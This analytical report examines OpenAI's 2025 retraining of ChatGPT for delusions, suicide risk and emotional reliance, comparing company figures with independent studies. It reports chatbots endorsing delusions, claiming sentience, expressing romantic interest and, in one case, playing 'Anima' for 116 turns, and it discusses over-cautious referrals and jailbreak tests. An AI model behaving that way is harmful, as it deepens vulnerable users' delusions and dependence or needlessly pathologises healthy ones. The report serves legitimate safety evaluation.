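OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends leaving training methods out of the company's published rules. It calls those rules "an interface, not an implementation" and notes that OpenAI may change its methods while wanting the same behavior. That is a fair reason, but outsiders still can't tell how broadly the model learned the intended behavior. The essay acknowledges that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

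### New rules in the Model Spec

As of April 11, 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had a rule against encouraging self-harm but none about delusions, mania or a user's ties to other people. The October 27 edition extended the self-harm rule to delusions and mania. Under the new wording, a model should acknowledge a user's feelings without affirming or escalating an ungrounded belief that might cause distress. It should also respond to indirect signs of suicide risk, such as a user's remark that everyone might be better off without them.

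In one of OpenAI's examples, a user feels wonderful after two nights without sleep and wants a flight to Iceland the next day to connect "the final dots". The model should suggest rest and a conversation with a professional or someone the user trusts. It breaks the rule if it searches for flights, even though doing so would be helpful for other users.

A new section, "Respect real-world ties", bars the model from any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human relationships. The model must not start flirting or act more intimate than the conversation warrants. It can offer to talk with a lonely user, but it shouldn't tell them how special they are or say it wishes it could hold them.

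Both rules are at the "root" level, the highest of five, so neither users nor outside developers may override them. For example, a developer who builds a companion app on OpenAI's models is not allowed to instruct a character to turn users against their friends. But the rank only describes how OpenAI wants the model to resolve conflicting instructions, and how well the model follows it depends on its training.

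Under another root rule, which addresses long conversations, the model should not let its own earlier messages change how it interprets the higher-level rules. This is the right aim, because a chatbot's past replies strongly influenced its later ones in the logs that Mehta and colleagues analyzed, but stating the rule does not make a model able to follow it.

Under an older section on mental health discussions, which OpenAI left unchanged, the model should not diagnose, recommend specific treatments, or change or quit the conversation. Kristie Carrier's proposal that ChatGPT automatically stop some conversations would therefore need either a different rule or a safeguard outside the model.

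OpenAI published the new rules 24 days after it began releasing the retrained model, and said the rules made some of its longstanding goals more explicit. The taxonomies, which it used to teach the model and to track its performance, probably shaped the training more than the published rules did.

### A reply to a frightened user

In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user at the end of a long conversation writes that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones, and begs for help making it stop.

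The retrained model's reply first acknowledges that the user is scared. It then states plainly that no aircraft can take or insert thoughts, and explains that people can feel targeted when they are anxious or overwhelmed. It suggests breathing slowly and naming things the user can see, touch and hear. It encourages the user to talk to a mental health professional, a doctor, or a trusted friend or relative, and gives the 988 crisis line. It ends with an offer to keep talking and a question about what feels most frightening.

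The reply takes the fear seriously without confirming the belief, as the rule on delusions requires. It directs the user toward people in their life by suggesting a friend or relative. It also follows the older mental health rules, since it names no illness, recommends no medication and doesn't end the conversation.

This reply is blunter, however, than the Model Spec's example, in which a stressed user believes that newscasters are reading their thoughts. In the approved reply, the model says it can't explain why newscasters would single the user out, adds that some people have such experiences under stress, and suggests talking to a clinician. It doesn't flatly deny the belief. The gentler version may work better, since contradicting a delusion often fails, but a terrified person asking for help might find a clear denial reassuring. OpenAI has not published evidence that either approach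 helps more.

OpenAI also leaves out the earlier part of the aircraft conversation. This reply would be an impressive recovery if the chatbot had spent the previous hundred messages agreeing with the user about the aircraft, but much easier to produce if those messages had been sober.

### Results on automated tests

OpenAI tested the August 15 and October 3 versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each harm. Automated graders scored the replies. The compliance rate is the share of replies that passed, and the last column shows how much the failure rate fell.

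| Area | Compliance, August | Compliance, October | Failures | Cut in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 73% → 8% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 23% → 9% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 50% → 3% | 94% |

ChatGPT improved most in the two areas for which OpenAI had no standard test when it released the August model. It improved least on suicide, which OpenAI had worked on for years, and its failure rate there is now the highest of the three.

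Part of the improvement may come from how OpenAI chose the test conversations. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models did not handle well. Suppose an old model fails on 10% of all messages and a new model fails on an unrelated 10%. On a test made up entirely of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 90%, although neither is better overall. This can't explain the whole improvement, because OpenAI also found fewer bad replies in real conversations, where it did not select for the old model's weaknesses. But the jump from 27% to 92% probably exaggerates the improvement.

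The addendum gives more detailed scores, again graded by language models. A reply passes if it contains nothing the relevant OpenAI policy disallows.

| Kind of content | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Non-violent hate | 80.0% | 85.3% |
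| Threatening hate | 78.0% | 79.1% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| Personal data | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| Sexual exploitation | 78.5% | 91.0% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 90.6% | 95.9% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Non-violent illicit behavior | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Violent illicit behavior | 78.2% | 83.4% |

The first two rows nearly match the announcement's figures, so they probably come from the same tests. If so, "92% compliant" means 92% of replies avoided disallowed content, which is a lower standard than giving the reply a clinician would have written.

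The self-harm rows don't match the announcement. Both August scores are above 80%, so they can't average to the 77% that OpenAI announced. OpenAI must have used another test or a stricter standard for that figure, and it doesn't explain which. On the addendum's two tests, failures fell by 47% for intent and 44% for instructions, compared with 61% in the announcement.

OpenAI used its remaining tests to check whether the update had made the model worse in other ways. They cover jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules), harmful requests that include images, and SimpleQA (a set of about 4,000 factual questions).

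| Test | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks: non-violent crime | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| Jailbreaks: violence | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| Jailbreaks: abuse, disinformation and hate | 96.7% | 98.1% |
| Jailbreaks: sexual content | 95.4% | 96.9% |
| Images: hate | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Images: extremism | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Images: illicit behavior | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Images: attack planning | 100% | 99.5% |
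| Images: self-harm | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Images: erotic content | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| SimpleQA: correct answers | 46% | 44% |
| SimpleQA: hallucinations (lower is better) | 49% | 52% |

The model got slightly worse at factual questions, but most other scores held steady or rose. The jailbreak results have no category for self-harm, delusions or emotional reliance, so they don't show how well the new training withstands a user trying to get around it, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did.

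OpenAI wrote the taxonomies used to both train and test the model, and it also selected the test conversations and built the graders. The tests are good evidence that the model learned much of what OpenAI wanted to teach, but weaker evidence that OpenAI taught it the right thing, which is one reason to want outside tests.

### What clinicians thought of the replies

Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model with GPT-4o, the older model named in many of the lawsuits. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired replies in difficult mental health conversations (n = 677), 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm (n = 630), and 42% fewer in conversations about emotional reliance (n = 507).

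These reductions are much smaller than the 89% and 94% from the automated tests for mental health and reliance. The figures are only loosely comparable, because the automated tests used the August version of GPT-5 as their baseline and the clinicians used GPT-4o. But unless GPT-4o handled such conversations much better than that version of GPT-5 did, either the clinicians judged responses more strictly than the automated graders or they saw conversations in which the new model had improved less.

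OpenAI doesn't report what share of replies the clinicians rejected, so a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 80% to 49%, which would leave a poor model, or from 10% to about 6%. The samples are also fairly small. If the 677 ratings were split evenly between the two models and clinicians rejected half of GPT-4o's replies, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 26% to 50%. The apparent differences between the three harms could easily be due to chance.

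The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. How much of that agreement could be due to chance depends on how often they rejected a reply. If they rejected half, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they rejected only a fifth, they would agree on 68% by chance, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

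So much disagreement makes it hard to treat any taxonomy as settled clinical opinion. But the disagreement doesn't by itself favor the new model. Random rating errors tend to shrink the measured difference between two models, so the true reduction could be larger.

The raters may also have favored the new model for other reasons. They came from the same network that supplied the ideal replies, and some clinicians may have done both jobs. A model that had learned to write like them would naturally appeal to them. OpenAI also doesn't report whether the raters knew which model had written each reply.

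### Results in real conversations

OpenAI estimates that, in production traffic, the share of replies falling short of its taxonomies dropped by 65% for mental health, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance, again compared with the August 15 version of GPT-5. The "65 to 80%" in the announcement's headline claim comes from these estimates.

The reductions for mental health and reliance are smaller than on the automated tests, which contain only difficult conversations. Suppose half of the August model's bad replies to delusional users came in conversations like those in the tests and half in more ordinary ones. If the update prevented 89% of the first half and 41% of the second, the total would fall by 65%. Grading mistakes could also shrink the measured reduction, since replies wrongly marked as bad would keep appearing however much the model improved.

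The suicide figure is slightly higher in production (65%) than on the test (61%). But OpenAI attributes the production figure to "additional safeguards and the improved model", and doesn't separate the effect of changes to the service from that of changes to the weights. A copy of the October model running by itself might therefore not achieve the full 65%. For the other two harms, OpenAI credits the model update alone.

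All three are relative reductions, and OpenAI hasn't published the rates behind them. If the August model answered 10% of suicidal messages badly, a 65% reduction would bring that down to 3.5%, compared with 0.35% if it had answered 1% badly.

Long conversations had been the best-known weakness of the earlier models. OpenAI built a new test from realistic long conversations, again choosing ones likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable. OpenAI says the October version is safer than the August model and holds up better as a conversation grows, but its written summary gives no matching percentage for the August model. The accompanying chart covers requests for self-harm or suicide instructions. It doesn't show whether the model would keep resisting a delusion for a thousand messages or avoid becoming someone's only confidant.

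### Better replies and harm to users

Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics notes that the New York Times published an essay by former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler the day after the announcement. Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* reports that Adler argued the company still wasn't doing enough about these problems. The October figures can't show whether he is right, because they measure what ChatGPT wrote, not what happened to the people who read it.

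Fewer bad replies should mean less harm, but not necessarily in proportion. Suppose 70 people each receive one bad reply in a short chat, and one person receives 30 in a conversation that lasts for months. A model that avoided 65 of the 70 isolated replies would give 65% fewer bad replies overall, but the person in the most danger would still receive all 30.

Even a good reply may not help a user, who may ignore a referral, or feel rejected by a more reserved chatbot and move to another one. To learn whether the retraining reduced harm, OpenAI would need to compare people who received the new replies with similar people who did not, and see whether the first group slept better, saw more of their friends or got treatment more often. Its announcement contains no such comparison.

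## Whether the retraining works in independent tests and later models

OpenAI's figures for the October 2025 retraining come from tests it designed and ran itself. Outside researchers have since run their own tests. The main ones cover ChatGPT shortly before the retraining and three later models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They don't compare the August 15 and October 3 versions of GPT-5, so they can show how far OpenAI's models have improved, but not how much of the improvement came from that update.

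Many of these researchers test the models through the companies' APIs instead of the apps the public uses. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns and noted that testers almost never use the apps. API tests leave out much of the service around a model, so they reflect its training better than they reflect what a ChatGPT user sees.

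### ChatGPT before the retraining

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 16 simulated conversations of 12 turns each, in which a user's odd ideas develop into a delusion. All eight tended to go along with the delusion.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used 18 real cases of harm to generate 2,160 scenarios about psychosis, suicide, homicide, depression, anorexia and addiction, and ran each one on GPT-5 and three open-weight models. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, classified 37% of the replies as making further harm more likely, 53% as making it less likely and 10% as making little difference. It graded without the earlier conversation, so it could miss replies that were harmful only in context. The 37% pools all four models, so it is weak evidence about GPT-5 alone.

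For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2026), Shen, Hamati and colleagues wrote 79 messages containing psychotic symptoms and 79 similar messages without them. On August 28 and 29, 2025, they used the ChatGPT web app to send all 158 to GPT-5 Auto (the default for paying users), GPT-4o and the free version. Clinicians who didn't know which version had replied rated each answer as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

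For GPT-5 Auto, the odds of a less appropriate reply were 9 times as high for psychotic messages as for control messages. The ratio was 14 for GPT-4o and 43 for the free version. These ratios compare odds, not probabilities, so if 10% of replies to the control messages were bad, a ratio of 9 would mean that 50% of replies to the psychotic ones were.

The uncertainty ranges for GPT-5 Auto and GPT-4o overlap widely. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told The Washington Times (2026) that they found no statistically meaningful difference between the two, despite OpenAI's claims about GPT-5's safety. In its own test, OpenAI also found the August model weak in difficult mental health conversations.

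In OpenAI's October figures, clinicians found a much smaller improvement over GPT-4o than automated graders found over the August version of GPT-5. The different baselines probably don't explain the gap, because Shen and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4o was better than the August version of GPT-5.

Psychologists at King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK found that the free version of ChatGPT-5 still gave troubling and sometimes dangerous advice, according to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* (2025). The article appeared on December 2, two months after OpenAI began releasing the retrained model, so the psychologists may have tested that model, but the date alone isn't enough to be sure.

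### Older and newer models

The largest comparison of versions uses real conversations. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, took stretches of up to 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm. They chose stretches in which the original chatbot had shown a particular behavior, such as endorsing a delusion. They gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. Before the user's next message, they replaced that reply with the original chatbot's, so every model faced the same conversation.

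GPT-5.1 graded the replies, and its grades agreed moderately with those of human raters (kappa 0.51). For each behavior, the table gives the share of replies that showed it in the stretches of conversation chosen for that behavior.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
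| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 40.8% | 47.7% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (low reasoning) | 19.4% | 26.7% | 28.1% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (low reasoning) | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

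GPT-5.4, from March 2026, almost never endorsed a delusion, while GPT-4o did so in more than a third of its replies. But OpenAI's models did not improve steadily, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.4 also still expressed romantic interest in about a fifth of its replies in the romantic conversations.

The last column covers every reply in a stretch of conversation with a suicidal or self-harming user. A safe model needn't repeat its concern in every message, so it can score below 100%, but 5.7% is plainly too low.

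The test also shows how much the choice of conversations can distort a comparison. The original chatbots endorsed delusions in 85.4% of the replies in the chosen stretches. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, but when Moore and colleagues ran it again, it endorsed delusions in only 36.7%. They expected a drop because they had deliberately picked bad conversations. The rerun also lacked ChatGPT's system prompt and memory, and may have used a different snapshot of the model. Still, such a large drop without retraining is another reason to distrust the full size of OpenAI's jump from 27% to 92%, which came from a similarly built test.

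The comparison may make GPT-5.4 look better than it is, because many of the conversations went wrong with GPT-4o in particular. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work, and the grader was an OpenAI model, which could miss some of the same problems GPT-5.4 misses.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested how soon a model detects that something is wrong. In November and December 2025 they sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. In the messages, a user who is stressed and worried about online privacy gradually becomes psychotic. Four psychology students rated the replies.

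GPT-4o first treated the messages as a possible mental health problem on day 22, GPT-5.1 Thinking on day 14 and GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7. Anthropic's models improved more, from day 21 with Claude Opus 4.1 to day 5 with Opus 4.5, and from never with Claude Sonnet 4 to day 6 with Sonnet 4.5.

Neither version of GPT-5.1 advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. Sterna and colleagues count this as a failure because the user's delusions had come to include the chatbot. The three Claude 4.5 models gave this advice on 23 to 28 of the 30 days. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should not quit a conversation about mental health. This may have made GPT-5.1 less likely to suggest a break, though a model can suggest one without ending the conversation. ChatGPT's break reminders come from the service rather than the model, so someone running GPT-5.1 outside ChatGPT might never see one.

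### Why each new model needs the training again

When a company trains a new model from scratch, the new weights contain none of the old model's post-training. OpenAI can reuse its clinicians' replies, its taxonomies and its tests, but it has to use them to train the new model and check the result. If it instead trains the old model further, some of the earlier behavior will probably survive, but training for other goals can weaken it. This happened in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

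Models released under one name can also differ. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 mini endorsed delusions in 0.2% of replies, and the even smaller GPT-5.4 nano did so in 4.0%. Nano discouraged violence in 32% of its replies in relevant conversations, compared with 51% for the full-size model. Higher reasoning effort, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, made little difference to GPT-5.4.

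OpenAI's standard tests now cover mental health emergencies and emotional reliance, so the company should notice if a new model loses the fix. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, write that OpenAI tried to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer while strengthening their safeguards, and reported that they handled mental health and emotional reliance better. The outside results broadly support this, except that GPT-5.1 never suggested a break. Each study used a different test, so the results don't form a single trend. They also don't show how OpenAI's models after GPT-5.4 behave, and those models need the same training and checks.

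### Short and long conversations

Nicholls and colleagues tested whether a model can recover after a conversation has gone wrong. In September 2025, one of them played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The version of GPT-5 Instant from before the retraining went along with Lee's belief for 116 turns. It called itself Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious and helped Lee log evidence for the simulation.

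In December, the researchers gave this conversation to five models as if each had written the chatbot's side. They then sent a new message in which the user, for example, planned to stop taking psychiatric medication or cut off his family. They tested 12 such messages with no earlier conversation, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116. They tested four more only after all 116 turns. Human raters who did not know which model had written each reply scored risky and safe behaviors from 0 to 3.

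GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116 turns. GPT-5.2 Instant's fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns, while its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. With no history, GPT-5.2 Instant suggested ways for Lee to test whether the world was real. After 50 turns, it refused, warned that his interpretations were becoming fixed, and apologized for earlier replies that its predecessor had written. Claude Opus 4.5 also became safer with more history, while Gemini 3 Pro became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast was already risky with no history.

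This is strong evidence that a model doesn't have to keep following the pattern of its own earlier messages, as models tended to do in the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analyzed. But the evidence comes from one invented conversation, with a single reply to most messages.

By contrast, when Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the test conversations in DelusionEval, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Bad replies in those earlier messages could explain some of the increase. After the researchers adjusted for how often the earlier replies showed the same behavior, each 100 extra messages still raised delusion-linked behavior by about 4 percentage points and relationship-building behavior by about 6.

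The two studies may be measuring different parts of a conversation. Without any history, Lee's messages can pass for philosophy or fiction, but the first 50 turns show that he is ill. The DelusionEval conversations usually contain clear signs of trouble within their first 20 messages, so hundreds more add little new evidence but a lot of text in the old style. A well-trained model could therefore become safer early in a conversation and then slowly less safe as it continues. Neither study tests this explanation.

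Risky behavior also tended to accumulate from turn to turn in a study of much shorter conversations, each at most 10 turns long. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) paired simulated users who had psychiatric vulnerabilities with consumer chatbots and scored each turn for clinical risks. Some newer models did better, but not all. The published version covers nine chatbots, 30 user profiles and 810 conversations, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. That is three conversations for each pairing of chatbot and profile.

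Even the longest of these tests is far shorter than the longest conversation in the real chat logs, which has 5,067 messages.

### Closed and open-weight models

Open-weight models are not always more likely than closed ones to endorse a delusion. In DelusionEval, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, endorsed delusions less often than the closed Claude Opus 4.7, and Grok 4.20, also closed, endorsed them most often. In the 30-day script, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 and three closed models, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, never detected that the user was becoming ill.

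The difference is clearer when a user is suicidal. The two Qwen models discouraged self-harm in only 6% to 18% of replies, depending on size and reasoning effort, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4. Qwen3.5-9B also praised users less than any other model tested and seldom expressed affection, so its low score for delusions may reflect a generally flat manner more than an ability to recognize illness.

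This comparison doesn't show that publishing a model's weights makes it less safe, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is closed and discouraged self-harm in only 21% of replies. Safety depends on how much relevant training the maker did, and OpenAI had done a great deal by the time it released GPT-5.4.

### How the outside results compare with OpenAI's

In DelusionEval, 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies showed delusion-linked behavior, compared with 50.3% of GPT-4o's, a reduction of 69%. Behavior that builds a relationship with the user fell by the same proportion, from 36.0% to 11.1%. OpenAI's clinicians had found that the October model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o. The reduction in DelusionEval may be larger because GPT-5.4 is better than the October model, or because the clinicians objected to faults that DelusionEval doesn't count.

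The outside test also counts some replies that may be harmless. Much of GPT-5.4's 15.6% comes from metaphysical themes, which a chatbot can discuss without endorsing a delusion. These themes appeared in 41% of its replies in the stretches of conversation chosen for them.

OpenAI's claim of more than 95% reliability in long conversations is compatible with DelusionEval's less reassuring results. OpenAI's chart covers requests for suicide or self-harm instructions, and GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm in the main version of DelusionEval, so both tests suggest that the newer models reliably withhold that kind of help. The models are less reliable at encouraging users to stay alive, especially late in a long conversation.

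### False alarms and cold replies

Some users had the opposite complaint when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, calling the new model cold and overly rigid. Nicholls and colleagues report that OpenAI has sometimes given way to such objections. The complaint deserves to be taken seriously, because a novelist writing in the voice of a paranoid man doesn't need a crisis line, and an adult with a psychiatric diagnosis may stop confiding in a chatbot that treats every strong feeling as a symptom.

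Because vulnerable users are rare, even a careful model could bother many more healthy people than it helps. If 0.07% of 800 million weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a model needlessly suggests professional help to 0.5% of the others, it would do this to about 4 million people a week, or about seven for every user who shows the signs. An unneeded suggestion usually does far less harm than a missed crisis, but it can still do harm if it drives people to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

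Sterna and colleagues come closest to measuring over-caution. On day 3 of their script, the user has slept badly, keeps thinking about being watched through his devices and asks whether companies can track people closely enough to influence them. Claude Haiku 4.5 already treated this as a clinical problem and advised him to step away from the chatbot. The researchers call this "premature medicalization", since a person with passing odd experiences may first need reassurance and help with the distress. But the user in the script later becomes psychotic, so the warning was not a false alarm. To count false alarms, researchers need simulated users who stay well.

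Shen and colleagues had messages suitable for counting needless referrals among their 79 controls, but used them as a baseline for inappropriate replies instead. In DelusionEval, a classifier labeled 5.4% of all replies as refusals and 6.5% as disclaimers. Those conversations all came from people who reported harm, so the percentages don't show how often a model refuses a healthy adult.

Nicholls and colleagues measured warmth, and their results suggest that a safe model can also be warm. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest warmth score, 2.80 out of 3 after the full conversation, and was one of the two safest models. GPT-4o was the least warm on average, at 1.77, but they tested the original May 2024 release, not the later version that many users grew attached to. GPT-5.2 was about as safe as Claude but wrote long replies full of bullet points, which the researchers thought could feel like a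 manual.

A user may accept advice more readily from a warm chatbot that seems to care, but may also become more attached to it. Discussing the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, epachesky's newsletter post *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail at supporting users’ mental health?* notes that fixing one harm can increase emotional dependence. Reading strange messages more charitably involves a similar trade-off. GPT-5.2 treated some of Lee's first messages as metaphor, which would suit a novelist but could miss an early chance to help someone who is ill.

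### What happens to the user

Morrin and his coauthors argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that researchers must measure what happens to users as well as test transcripts. None of these tests can do that, because their users are scripts, simulations or old chat logs. On 28 days of the 30-day script, Claude Haiku 4.5 told the user to stop talking to it, and the script sent its next message each time. A real person might have called a doctor on day 3, or felt insulted and switched to Grok.

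GPT-5.2's most inventive reply raises the same problem. Lee asks for a letter explaining the simulation to his family. The model declines and instead drafts one in which he tells them that his thoughts have been frightening and that he can't carry this alone. A clinician might well approve of that letter, but nobody knows whether a man in Lee's state would send it.

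## What OpenAI changed in the service around the model

GPT-5.2 could draft a letter for Lee to send to his family, but it had no way to contact them. Since September 2025, OpenAI has changed the service around its models so that it can move a distressed user to a different model, carry warnings from one conversation to the next, estimate users' ages, and alert a parent or friend.

### Routing to another model

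ChatGPT already used a router to choose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI said that in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick.

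By September 28, OpenAI was testing the router. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the trigger more broadly as "sensitive and emotional topics" in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The router handles each message separately and switches models only temporarily. Users can find out which model is active by asking ChatGPT.

The router chooses a model for each message, so the safer model may have to take over a conversation that another model has been writing for weeks. When the usual model returns, the safer reply is in its input, which may make it more careful, but one such reply among hundreds might have little effect. The router also has to detect a problem before it can act, and a user who gradually develops a delusion while discussing physics may never send a message that triggers it.

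It can also react to harmless messages. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today* describes a Reddit user who mentioned that a storm had knocked over his plant. ChatGPT told him to breathe and that he was safe now. Other users objected to being moved to a model they considered worse even though they were paying for ChatGPT Plus.

Turley replied that OpenAI already routes difficult questions to reasoning models in a similar way, and that it always aims to give answers that follow the Model Spec. But a user with a hard math problem presumably wants the extra reasoning, while a user who chose GPT-4o for its manner doesn't want a different manner. OpenAI has a better case for overriding the user's choice of model when someone is in acute distress than when a conversation is merely emotional.

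OpenAI still listed routing among its changes in October 2025. Its May 2026 summary of safeguards for sensitive conversations doesn't mention routing, but OpenAI may still use it.

### Withdrawing GPT-4o

With routing, the original model still answers any message that doesn't trigger a switch, but withdrawing a model removes it for everyone, including people who would keep choosing it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but soon restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, along with GPT-5 Instant, on February 13, 2026.

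The safety case for retiring GPT-4o is strong. In DelusionEval, it endorsed delusions far more often than GPT-5.4. Retraining the default model also did not help people who had selected GPT-4o while it remained available.

But withdrawing a model can also hurt people. Someone who had confided in GPT-4o every evening lost it and got a model that some users found cold. The most attached users had the most to lose from its removal, but keeping it might also have harmed them most if it was deepening their dependence. A gradual change might be easier on them, but it would leave them with the riskier model for longer.

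Developers may still be able to use a model through the API after OpenAI retires it from ChatGPT. Moore and colleagues tested GPT-4o alongside GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026, so developers could probably still use GPT-4o after it was no longer in ChatGPT. An app built on GPT-4o could offer the same model without ChatGPT's routing or alerts.

### Safety summaries

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Monday that he wants to die, and on Thursday opens a new chat to ask how to find another home for his dog. The second message would normally call for practical advice, but after the first it may be a warning sign. The model can't take that into account unless the service gives it information about the first chat.

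In May 2026, OpenAI described a feature that does this. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of risk. The service keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from ChatGPT's general memory, which personalizes its replies. Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier context might matter and how long the model should consider it.

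OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use this context, for example by calming the conversation, withholding details or suggesting something safer. The feature is therefore partly trained into the model. The skill of using a note lies in the model's weights, but the notes and the system that writes and delivers them are part of the service.

OpenAI tested the updates on difficult conversations in which the risk became clear only over time. The table gives the improvement in safe responses.

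| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The first row covers risk that builds up within a single chat. The model already has that chat's earlier messages in its input, so those gains don't depend on notes from other chats.

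OpenAI doesn't give the rates behind these percentages, but we can use them to work out minimum failure rates before the updates. If "39%" means a relative increase in the rate of safe replies, the old rate was at most 72%, because a 39% increase on anything higher would exceed 100%. Without the updates, GPT-5.5 Instant must then have failed at least 28% of the suicide and self-harm tests across conversations and, by the same reasoning, at least 34% of the tests about harm to others. If OpenAI meant percentage points, these minimums would be higher. The tests were deliberately hard, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary use, but they suggest that the gap between chats was a serious weakness.

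Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more, because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat a harmless question as a sign of danger. The average doesn't show how serious the errors were. About a third of the summaries could have scored 5 and the rest 4, or five out of six could have scored 5 and the sixth the lowest mark. OpenAI says only that the summaries were generally accurate.

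OpenAI also checked whether the summaries made everyday chats worse. It found that replies written with and without them were broadly comparable, and that users had no meaningful preference between the two. That is some reassurance for ordinary users, but user preference is a weak test of safety, as the April 2025 update showed. The overall result could also hide bad experiences among the few people whose summaries are wrong.

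The summaries also raise a privacy problem, since the service keeps a record of some of the most sensitive things a person has told it. To address this, OpenAI limits what the summaries contain, how long it keeps them and when it uses them. OpenAI doesn't give the time limit in its announcement or say whether users can read or correct the summaries. For now, the feature covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so the model wouldn't get a summary about a growing delusion or dependence that involved none of these.

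### Parental controls and human review

On September 29, 2025, a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI let parents link their accounts with their teenagers' (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Either can send the invitation, but the other has to accept. At launch, linking automatically reduced graphic content, romantic and violent role-play, and extreme beauty ideals in the teenager's chats. Parents can set quiet hours, when ChatGPT won't work, and turn off its voice, memory or image features, but they can't read the conversations.

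Linking accounts also turns on alerts. If software detects that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they find signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. According to OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, the company also notifies parents when it bans a linked account over conversations about violence.

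This change extended human review to self-harm, but only for teenagers with linked accounts. The earlier lack of such review is at issue in Kristie Carrier's suit. Reviewers can discard the software's false alarms, but their review takes time, and a user who thinks a chat is private may not want a stranger to read it.

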